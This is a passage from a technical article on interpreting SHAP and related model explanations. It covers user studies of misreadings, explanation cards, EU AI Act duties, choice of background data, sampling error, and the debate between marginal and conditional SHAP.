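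Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they borrow from software. Programmers can use a tool without knowing how it works inside until they meet a case where the hidden details matter. Similarly, a reader can find the longest SHAP bar without knowing the formula, but needs to know something about it to see that the bar doesn't show how changing the feature would affect the prediction. The interviewees didn't realize they lacked this knowledge, so they made up a plausible rule and applied it.

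To test whether supplying the missing information would prevent the mistakes, the researchers put all three explanations side by side in a dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the information needed to answer every question, but people tended to settle on a favourite instead of using each one for what it could show. One person had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and used the ICE curves for everything.

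A chatbot that used a language model to work out what a person wanted to know and then showed them a suitable explanation did little better. It didn't say why the earlier explanation couldn't answer their question. After reading about SHAP, one interviewee still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. With only nine people and no comparison group, the interviews can't show how often such mistakes persist, but they suggest that people can get the right answer without learning what was wrong with their first one.

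### Telling readers what an explanation cannot show

Research on teaching shows that students often keep a misconception when a text gives them only the correct facts. They do better when the text also names the mistake, explains why it is wrong and offers something in its place. Xuan and colleagues applied this approach when they rebuilt their chatbot. When the explanation on the screen can't answer a user's question, the new version first tells the user why and then shows one that can.

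They tested it in an online experiment with 316 people. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw ICE curves, and each half was split into three groups. The first group saw only the chart and a short note on what it shows. The second could also question a chatbot that stated the chart's limits. The third had all of this plus a second explanation. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Participants could answer four of the questions from the chart. For the other six, the correct choice was "cannot tell from this explanation".

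| Help during practice | SHAP: four answerable questions | SHAP: six unanswerable questions | SHAP: all ten, as reported | ICE: six unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 49.3% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 61.5% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also adds a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 76.0% | 60.6% |

Two of the overall SHAP figures don't match the separate rates for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, those rates would give 44.3% overall for the first group and 71.6% for the third, not 49.3% and 76.0%. The gain from the first group to the third is about 27 percentage points with either pair of figures.

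With only the chart and the note, people recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable SHAP questions, about the same as random clicking (28%). Adding a statement of limits raised this by 21 percentage points, and adding the second explanation raised it by another 16. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation helps because the contrast shows people what the first one is for. Even with both additions, people got about a third of these questions wrong.

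Several features of the design probably made the chatbots look better. Only the groups with a chatbot had instructions to find out what the chart could and couldn't show, and the suggested questions on their screen closely resembled some of the test questions. These groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group. This preparation might have made people choose "cannot tell" more often, but that can't explain all of the improvement, because the SHAP groups also improved on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was wrong.

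The test came immediately after practice and used the same model and the same kinds of question, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other charts. Most participants were lay people, so the results may not hold for analysts. The experiment also had no group that read a fixed list of limits, which most providers would find easiest to supply.

The scoring also could not detect one mistake. Participants got credit for naming the features with the longest SHAP bars as those with the biggest "impact", but someone who wrongly believed that removing such a feature would change the model's score by the length of its bar would have given the same answer.

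People who learned only the limits of the SHAP chart rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same chart alone. The rating recovered when the chatbot added a second explanation. A company that wants its explanations to look complete therefore has a reason not to mention what they leave out, unless it is willing to supply the missing part.

### The SHAP explanation card

Readers can't ask a printed chart questions as they can a chatbot, so the provider has to anticipate them. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose are an attempt to do this. The provider works out which conclusions readers are likely to draw, checks them against the model and prints the result with the explanation. The SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction for a heart patient, and the provider makes it in four steps.

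1. **Choose a local region.** The provider finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and draws the smallest box that contains them. In the published example, the box covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, along with limits on the other features. The card lists these ranges, so the doctor can see which patients it applies to.
2. **Plot the neighbours' SHAP values.** Each feature has its own dependence plot, with a red dot for the patient and blue dots for the neighbours. If neighbours of the same age have very different SHAP values for age, the doctor can see that this patient's value isn't typical.
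3. **Fit a curve through the dots.** The curve estimates the SHAP value from the feature alone, and serves as a rough guide to the feature's effect on the prediction.
4. **Add an envelope of actual prediction changes.** For every patient in the region, the provider varies the feature, records how the model's prediction changes, and shifts the resulting ICE curve up or down until it passes through that patient's dot. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of the shifted curves at each value of the feature.

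In symbols, the shifted curve for patient i and feature j is:

cᵢ(x) = f(x, with patient i's other features) − f(patient i) + φⱼ(patient i)

To use the envelope, the doctor starts at a patient's dot and moves sideways to a new value. Suppose the dot for a 43-year-old is at −0.22 and the dotted lines at age 53 are at −0.05 and 0.05. If this patient were ten years older and otherwise the same, the model's output would be between 0.17 and 0.27 higher.

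The envelope exposes when a dependence plot rises while the prediction falls, as with the earlier model f = 3x₁ − 4x₁x₂ and the background point (0, 0). Suppose the region contains two cases, (0, 1) and (1, 1), whose dots for x₁ are at heights 0 and 1. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 1, so the shifted curve through the first dot falls from 0 to −1, and the curve through the second falls from 2 to 1. At x₁ = 1 the envelope stretches from −1 to 1. Someone who starts at the first dot can't tell whether the prediction would rise or fall, only that it would change by at most 1.

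A wide envelope means that the dots and the fitted curve are unreliable for predicting what a change would do. It doesn't mean that the SHAP values are wrong. In an additive model the shifted curves coincide and the envelope shrinks to a single line, so its width shows how much interactions matter for this feature in this region, but someone still has to decide what width is too wide.

Günther and colleagues also prove that a model must be close to additive in a region where each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature. If, for each of d features, the variance in the SHAP value that the feature doesn't explain averages at most ε, then some additive model matches the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This bound can be loose, since with eight features and ε = 0.01 it is 0.64, which allows a typical error of 0.8 on the scale of the model's output. The envelope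 is more useful to a doctor because it comes from actual predictions.

They also prove a result about informativeness, meaning whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. SHAP values alone may fail this test for complex models, but they pass if the provider adds a region in which the values stay within sufficiently small stated limits. These limits needn't be very small. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and its prediction is 0.7, the limits can add up to anything below 0.7. A card can therefore be informative in this technical sense and still be of little use to a doctor.

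The envelope covers only the patients in the data, not everyone who might fit in the box. It also varies one feature at a time, whereas a real patient who gets older may also develop higher blood pressure.

Critics of attributions could add that the card shows the effect of a change through its envelope, which consists of ICE curves rather than SHAP values, and that for a single patient, that patient's own ICE curve is enough. SHAP adds a division of the prediction into shares, and the card lets the doctor check whether similar patients have similar shares. Most users of SHAP have a larger role in mind for it. Günther and colleagues present the card as a way to show when a reading holds, not as a way to make SHAP values meaningful for every model.

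Nobody has tested the cards on readers, and Günther and colleagues leave that to future work. The SHAP card may be too hard, since the doctor has to interpret dots, a fitted curve and two dotted lines for every feature. The counterfactual card is much easier because it is written in plain sentences. A rejected loan applicant learns from it that savings of 100 marks would lead to approval, that more savings would do no harm, and that the advice may fail if the applicant opens a checking account or changes jobs. The dashboard interviews suggest that people can misuse extra charts, but the cards also include written guidance, which the dashboard lacked.

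### Descriptions written by language models

Providers can have a language model describe each plot in words, rather than write the guidance themselves. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that sends ChatGPT the plot, a table of SHAP values, descriptions of the features and some background on the purpose of the model being explained. The package then prompts it to write an explanation suited to a general reader or an expert.

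During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused two labels on the waterfall plot: E[f(X)], the average prediction, and f(x), the prediction for the individual case. This could lead a patient to mistake the average risk for their own. The package therefore gives the language model a "guard prompt" that defines the symbols and states that a prediction isn't a diagnosis.

The package's own example shows a subtler problem that definitions don't prevent. The plot is a global bar chart for a model that predicts liver disease, with the liver enzyme AST at the top. The generated text explains that high AST levels might indicate liver damage and that AST is very important to the model. Both statements are reasonable, but together they may lead the reader to conclude that the model predicts disease when AST is high. The bars show only the average size of each feature's attributions, not their sign,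 so the direction comes from general medical knowledge. The language model has filled the gap much as a human reader would, and in fluent prose the reader can't tell what it has added to the chart.

Dwiyanti and colleagues report that users found the charts with text more understandable than the charts alone. They asked participants how well they felt they understood the charts, not what they concluded from them, so the study can't show whether the text prevented errors. Participants in the 2025 study with 200 people also gave high ease ratings to explanations that they then misread. The package's example used GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer models probably confuse the symbols less often. It is harder to stop models from adding plausible medical facts, because those facts are usually true.

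The experiment with 316 people shows that language models can reduce errors under tighter conditions. Its chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, but ordinary code computed every SHAP value and drew every chart. The researchers also gave the language model a written account of each method's purpose, how it works and which conclusions it cannot support. Even so, in a check of 100 questions, the model chose a suitable tool for only 83.

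Such a written account can contain errors too. The one for SHAP describes the chart to the language model as comparing the applicant with "an average applicant". This is right if the background data are a single average case, but SHAP more often starts from the average of many predictions. In the earlier example, f(x) = x², the base value is 4, but the average case is x = 0, for which the prediction is 0. A chatbot would repeat the mistake to every user, so someone who knows the method has to check the text first.

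### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, places some duties of this kind on companies. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. A software firm that sells a diagnostic model is a provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

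| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 13 | Enable deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Providers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 13 |
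| 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | Deployers of most Annex III systems | See below |

Article 4 comes closest to requiring trained readers, and the 2026 amendment weakened it. The older version required companies to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, according to *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The preamble to the amending law, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that this duty burdened smaller companies in particular and didn't suit every organisation. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to *EU AI Act*, a guide from the German learning platform AI Campus. An employer can therefore comply without teaching anyone to read a SHAP plot.

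Article 13 fits the provider view best. Günther and colleagues explain that the instructions for use must include, where applicable, the system's features relevant to explaining its output and the information deployers need to interpret that output. The article doesn't require SHAP or any other explanation method. But a provider who supplies SHAP plots for interpreting a prediction, without saying what they do and don't show, would have trouble arguing that deployers can interpret the output properly. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help providers meet this duty, though no court or regulator has to accept them.

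Article 14, in its 2024 wording, requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that lets the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and correctly interpret its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. An overseer who reads a rising dependence plot as a rising prediction is not interpreting the output correctly, and the provider shares responsibility for making a correct reading possible.

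Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. EU data protection law already requires some form of explanation for decisions made entirely by machine. A rejected loan applicant could use Article 86, but a patient generally could not use it to get an explanation of a diagnostic device's role, because such devices fall under Annex I. A bank that bought its model must still give the explanation, so it depends on what the provider has told it.

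The 2026 amendment also set the later dates for Articles 13 and 14. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. Article 86 isn't among the delayed requirements, and the Act's original general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how useful it will be before December 2027.

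Until then, much depends on technical standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing. Once the EU's Official Journal references them, authorities will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the requirements they cover. Providers will have a strong reason to state an explanation's limits if the standards require it, but a SHAP plot alone may be enough if the standards require only an explanation.

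## Which cases the prediction is compared with

A provider who wants to say what a SHAP plot means has to start with the background data, because every marginal SHAP value compares the explained case with the cases in that data. No background suits every question, but the choice is not arbitrary, because most backgrounds are unsuitable once the question is definite.

### How the background changes the values

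Each row uses the same two-feature model as before, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, explained at (1, 1), where the output is 4. Only the background point changes.

| Background point | Base value | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

In the third row, moving x₁ from 2 to 1 lowers the output from 4 to 2 if x₂ is still unknown, and from 7 to 4 if x₂ is already known. These changes of −2 and −3 average −2.5. For the same model and case, x₁ raises the output in the first row and lowers it in the third, because its value of 1 is higher than the comparison value of 0 in the first row and lower than the 2 in the third. The last two rows have the same base value but opposite signs. A waterfall plot shows the base value but not the cases behind it, so a reader can't tell from the plot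 which cases the prediction is compared with.

With several background cases, each SHAP value is the average of the values computed against each case separately. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v with fixed weights, and v is itself an average over the background cases, so averaging before or after applying the formula gives the same result. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved this in *The Explanation Game: Explaining Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Values*, a different paper from the 2025 one with the same main title. A background of (0, 0) and (2, 0) gives x₁ a value of (2.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 0 and x₂ a value of (1.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 2. If three quarters of the cases are (0, 0) and one quarter are (2, 0), x₁ gets 1.25. An analyst can give x₁ any value from −2.5 to 2.5 by changing only the mix of background cases.

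The zero in the even mix is the average of two large values that cancel out. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had a SHAP value of only 3, yet it had the largest value of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single background cases. They advise analysts to look at how the values vary across these comparisons before relying on the average.

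Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, give an even simpler example. Their model adds up four features, and the case is (1, 2, 3, 4). Against a background of zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random points with every feature between 0 and 10, the base value is 20.36 and the SHAP values are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. All four signs change, and the first feature goes from having the smallest bar to having the largest. Geada and colleagues say that the second set reflects the model's workings poorly. But those values are correct for a comparison with the random points, since all four features are below their average of about 5, and the first is furthest below.

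Zero is often not a natural starting point. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which, against a background of zeros, a man's gender has a SHAP value of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though both versions of the model make identical predictions. Using the average of each feature as the background removes this problem, but the background is then a person who is half male and half female. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point.

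Replacing many background cases with their average can also change the SHAP values. In the earlier example, f(x) = x², the SHAP value at x = 1 is −3 against the background points −2 and 2, but 1 against their average, 0. The two results are the same for a linear model but may differ for other models.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) compares several plausible backgrounds on four known functions. One was −2 sin(x₁) + 1.5|x₂| + 0.125x₃², explained at (1, 1, 1).

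| Background | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single point (0, 0, 0) | −1.68 | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| Independent values spread around 0 (standard deviation 1) | −1.68 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Independent values close to the case (standard deviation 0.25) | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The second feature's attribution drops from 1.50 to 0.31 because the typical size of x₂ in the spread-out background is about 0.8, so a size of 1 is not unusual. In the last row, the attributions nearly vanish because the background cases closely resemble the case being explained. Herren and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle which Shapley values to use in general, since the background is part of what the values measure. They also tried a background with correlated features, which changed the results again.

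### Matching the background to the question

In Merrick and Taly's procedure, the analyst first writes down a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" and then chooses background cases that represent Q. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, the essay's author probably wants to know what separates it from essays with an A−, so the background should be those essays rather than all the essays.

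Merrick and Taly studied a model that predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. The model gave one applicant with a high income a risk score of 0.28, which meant rejection, and they explained that score twice.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the background | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
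| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The lender is assumed to accept 15% of applications, so "all applicants" are mostly people it would also reject. This applicant's credit score and debts make no net difference to the prediction when the comparison is with all applicants, but both lower the applicant's chances when it is with accepted applicants. Someone who wanted to know why the application was rejected and saw only the first column, which uses all applicants, would wrongly conclude that credit score and debt had nothing to do with it. That column is the right one for an analyst who wants to know why the prediction is twice the average.

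When the applicant is compared with similar people, the result depends on what "similar" means. Merrick and Taly studied a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 and explained its surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person. They computed the SHAP values against many single background cases and grouped the cases that gave similar results. The largest group, 55% of the cases, consisted of people much like the person in question, and against them no feature had a value larger than 0.02. Their predictions were low too, so comparing the person with them can't explain the low prediction. Another group, about 10% of the cases, had an average prediction of 0.67. Against that group, marital status had a value of −0.28 and education −0.15.

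A more useful background consists of people who are similar to the applicant in one respect and different in another. An applicant who asks why the bank approved a colleague with the same salary needs a background of approved applicants with that salary. Income then gets a SHAP value of exactly zero, as x₁ did against (1, 0), because replacing the applicant's income with a background income changes nothing. This zero comes from the choice of background, and the model may still depend heavily on income.

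| Applicant's question | Background | Meaning of a bar that raises the risk | What the applicant must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my score higher than usual? | All applicants | The feature raises the score relative to applicants in general | Most of them may have been rejected, so a short bar doesn't clear a feature of blame for the rejection |
| Why was I rejected when others weren't? | Approved applicants | The feature raises the score relative to people who got a loan | Changing that feature alone may not lead to approval |
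| Why was I rejected when people on my salary weren't? | Approved applicants with the same salary | The feature raises the score relative to those people | Income has no bar because everyone in the comparison has the same income |

Chen and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. If the background consists of older men, the SHAP values explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of other older men. Age will then usually have a smaller SHAP value than in a comparison with the whole population, even if the model relies most on age.

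Another approach is to choose a prediction and find background cases that produce it. Geada and colleagues did this for a model of Californian house prices, using software to generate cases whose predicted price was roughly the lowest in the data. Nearly all the SHAP values became positive, since almost anything about an ordinary house raises its price above the cheapest. They recommend such backgrounds for people without technical training, because a sentence such as "compared with the cheapest blocks, the number of rooms added $50,000" is easy to follow.

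For loans they suggest telling applicants how far their income was below that of a "perfect candidate" and how much this reduced their probability of approval. Many applicants would take this as a promise that earning the missing amount would raise their probability by the amount lost. That is guaranteed only if the model is additive. The software also makes up the perfect candidates, so they may have a combination of income, age and debt that no real applicant has. Choosing a target prediction doesn't determine which case to compare with either. The earlier points (2, 0) and (0, 4) both have an output of 4, but comparing with them gives attributions of opposite signs.

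In a more basic objection, *VARSHAP* (2025) reports that the SHAP values for a point changed significantly when the data changed only in a distant region, and calls this an inherent flaw. It is a flaw for someone who wants to know how the model behaves near the case, but SHAP values should change this way when they are used to compare an applicant with the population. If a few very rich people join the background data, an ordinary income is further below average, and its SHAP value should reflect that.

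Small differences in the background data usually matter much less. *RelShap* (2026) argues that drawing the background from the training data rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. It adds that a heavily skewed background can seriously distort an explanation, and cites Fool SHAP, a method that does this on purpose.

Even a well-formed question leaves some choices open. "Approved applicants" could mean those of the past year or the past ten, at one branch or at all of them, and a lender can pick the group that makes a suspicious feature look harmless. Stating the assumptions behind an attribution may therefore not be enough to make it sound, because the person stating them may have an interest in the result. But if the lender states which background group it used, an auditor can rerun the explanation with a different one.

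### Sampling error

Analysts often use a small random sample of the data as the background, because the number of model runs grows in proportion to the background's size. The resulting SHAP values are exact relative to that sample but only estimate the values for the population. In the four-feature sum, with features spread evenly between 0 and 10, the true averages are 5 and the SHAP values should be −4, −3, −2 and −1. The 100 random points gave −2.34 for the third feature, an error of 17%.

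Because each SHAP value is an average over background cases, the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. Merrick and Taly give the 95% confidence interval as:

average ± 1.96 × s / √N

Here N is the number of background cases and s is the standard deviation of the feature's SHAP values across them. For the hour of the day in the bicycle model, 100 background cases gave a value of −10 with an interval from −36 to 15, so the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so narrowing the first interval to plus or minus 5 rentals would take about 2,600 cases.

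Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested how the number of background cases affects a summary ranking. They trained a neural network on intensive-care records to predict which patients would die, drew 100 random backgrounds of each size from 100 to 1,000 cases, and recomputed the SHAP values each time. The variance of the SHAP values for age fell by a factor of about 14 between the smallest and largest backgrounds. They measured the stability of the exact feature order with a score that is 1 when neighbouring features always appear in the same order. It averaged 0.43 with 100 background cases and only 0.64 with 1,000. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle. The study used one dataset and one type of model, so the results don't show how many cases are enough elsewhere.

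Explanations of single predictions can be even less stable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained a neural network's predictions for 9,000 borrowers five times each, using a new random background of 100 people every time. The set of three most important features differed in 49% of the comparisons between two runs, and the top feature differed in 43%. With 1,600 background cases, the set of three differed in 19%. Because the software could try every subset of the ten features, the differences probably came mainly from the choice of background cases.

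The SHAP values moved little in these runs, but features with bars of similar length changed places. On two smaller datasets the top feature changed less often, in about 4% and 6% of comparisons. The problem can still be serious for an individual. For one German loan applicant with a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk, the first run ranked the size of the loan, existing credits and the length of the loan highest, while another ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. A bank that sent this applicant the top three reasons would have sent a partly random selection. Some of the variation in this case came from sampling the subsets of 16 features, which a larger background wouldn't fix.

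K-means clustering is a common way to get stable results from a small background. It sorts the data into groups, and the centre of each group is used as a background case. Chen and colleagues recommend it for small backgrounds because it covers the data better than a few random rows. In the house-price model, Geada and colleagues found that using 100 cluster centres gave much the same explanation as using all 16,512 training cases.

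Hwang and colleagues found that, on the data about 9,000 borrowers, backgrounds compressed with k-means gave nearly the same answer every time. For a decision tree, however, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. The x² example shows how this can happen, because a single cluster centre would be the average point, 0, and would give the same misleading value every time. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that a compressed background gives the same explanation as the full one.

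Analysts often use 100 background cases because the SHAP software has encouraged that number. Merrick and Taly noted in 2019 that KernelSHAP displayed a warning when an analyst supplied more than 100. Yuan and colleagues reported that the documentation suggested 100 random cases were adequate, and Hwang and colleagues still describe 100 as the size widely used in the official tutorials and documentation. Using 100 cases limits computing time but doesn't guarantee accuracy. For the 9,000 borrowers, one run with 100 background cases took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

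SHAP tutorials often use the first 100 rows of the training data, which Geada and colleagues consider just as arbitrary as 100 random rows. The first rows can be a worse choice than random ones if the file is sorted by date, because they may all come from the same week. A confidence interval won't show that they don't represent the rest of the data.

### Neighbourhoods and encodings

LIME has no background in this sense, but its user makes a similar choice, the width of the neighbourhood, which can change the sign of the result. Take f(x) = x³ − x, explained at x = 0. A straight line fitted to points spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a slope of −0.4. If the points run from −2 to 2, the slope is 1.4. The function falls close to x = 0 but rises overall between −2 and 2, so a reader who sees only the slope can't tell which behaviour it describes.

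LIME can also depend on the training data. Geada and colleagues point out that the original method uses these data to decide how far to vary each feature in a table, although *VARSHAP* reports that LIME's explanations stayed stable when distant data changed. When no training data are available, Geada and colleagues instead make small random changes around the case. Repeated runs of LIME can also give different explanations, because it draws its altered cases at random.

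The way an analyst encodes the features also changes the comparison. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed that grouping ages into ranges or merging racial categories before computing the explanation can make age or race look much less important, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a linear model adds one point per year of age, and the background consists of people aged 30, 40, 40 and 50. A 30-year-old applicant's SHAP value for age is 30 − 40 = −10. If the analyst puts everyone under 50 in one group and replaces their ages with the group's median, 40, the applicant counts as 40, the background average becomes 42.5, and the SHAP value shrinks to 40 − 42.5 = −2.5.

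The grouped values add up to the model's output for a 40-year-old, not for the applicant. Hwang, Bell and colleagues warn that a lender could use such grouping to hide a model's reliance on age. An honest analyst could also hide it by accident while tidying up a chart. Splitting a feature into several columns causes the opposite problem by scattering its importance over several bars. To see the total effect of race, for example, the reader has to add up the SHAP values of all the columns that encode it.

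## What happens when features are correlated

When features are correlated, marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP can give different values for the same prediction, even with the same background data. Marginal SHAP assigns credit according to the model's formula, while conditional SHAP assigns it according to the information each feature carries. Researchers have argued for years about which is right.

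### Two value functions

Let x be the case to explain, X a random case from the data, S the set of known features and S̄ the set of unknown ones. E stands for an average. The two value functions are:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Marginal SHAP averages over every case in the data, while conditional SHAP averages only over cases that share the known values with x. If the only known feature is an age of 70, marginal SHAP uses blood pressures from people of all ages, and conditional SHAP uses only those from 70-year-olds.

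Suppose the model is f = x₁, so it never uses x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The case to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is known, because an x₂ of 1 makes an x₁ of about 0.9 likely. With marginal SHAP, x₁ adds 1 in either order, so the SHAP values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With conditional SHAP, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, which averages 0.55. x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.45, so it gets almost half the credit even though the model ignores it.

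Now suppose the correlation is perfect, so x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case. The models f = 2x₁ and f = x₁ + x₂ then give the same output for everyone. At (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives (2, 0) for f = 2x₁ and (1, 1) for f = x₁ + x₂. Conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for both, because either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing. A programmer looking for the column that f = 2x₁ uses would find (1, 1) misleading. An auditor who cares only about how the models treat real people would find it odd that marginal SHAP gives different explanations for two models that treat them identically.

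### The argument for following the formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP with the conditional value function but computed the marginal one as an approximation that assumes independent features. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the marginal function is the correct one to use, and that replacing it with better estimates of the conditional function makes SHAP worse.

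Their argument separates a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Age and blood pressure are linked in people, but a user can type any age next to any blood pressure. The numbers entered are what cause the output. To find the effect of one of them, an analyst sets it to a chosen value and leaves the others to vary as they normally do. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, this is:

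E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why people also call this version "interventional". The analyst doesn't need to know what causes what in the outside world, and the result doesn't support claims about causes there.

Janzing and colleagues object mainly that conditional SHAP credits features the model doesn't use. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the value function v rather than to the model, and learning x₂ raises the conditional v from 0 to 0.9. But most readers of a SHAP plot would take a long bar to mean that the model uses the feature.

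They also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and found that marginal SHAP came closer to the correct attributions. They used the feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean as the correct attribution. This is exactly the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, so their choice of benchmark made the result almost inevitable.

### Combinations that never occur

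Marginal SHAP runs the model on inputs that combine feature values from different real cases, and when features are correlated, some of these combinations are impossible. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half the people in the data are adults with a licence and half are children without one. The model outputs 1 for the adults and 0 for the children. It also produces some output for a child with a licence (c) and for an adult without one (d), but no training case ever tested these outputs. For an adult with a licence, the marginal SHAP values are:

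age: (1 + d − c) / 4

licence: (1 + c − d) / 4

| c | d | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |

All three models give the same predictions for everyone in the data. How credit is divided between the features depends entirely on what the model predicts for people who aren't in the data. In the last row, being an adult appears to lower the prediction sharply. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 in every row.

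Large opposing values can also appear in a linear model. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ has the same output as f = x₁. At (1, 1), with both features averaging 0, the marginal SHAP values are 11 and −10 for a prediction of 1. These values describe the coefficients correctly, but a reader will think that two large effects nearly cancelled out, even though the data cannot separate the effects of x₁ and x₂.

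Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call the use of such mixtures a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". To measure the effect on explanations, they generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value from the other fifteen. They trained a model that detected the outliers with perfect accuracy, and counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest SHAP values.

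Marginal SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. The mixing causes the errors, because an ordinary point becomes an outlier when some of its features are replaced with those of a point with the opposite hidden value. The task favours conditional SHAP, since an outlier here is a point that breaks the correlations. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact conditional distributions, which analysts with real data don't know.

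### The argument for following the information

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prefer conditional SHAP because v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. If best means the smallest squared error, the best guess is the conditional average. For example, a doctor who knows only that a patient is 70 would estimate the patient's risk using blood pressures typical of 70-year-olds, not those of 20-year-olds.

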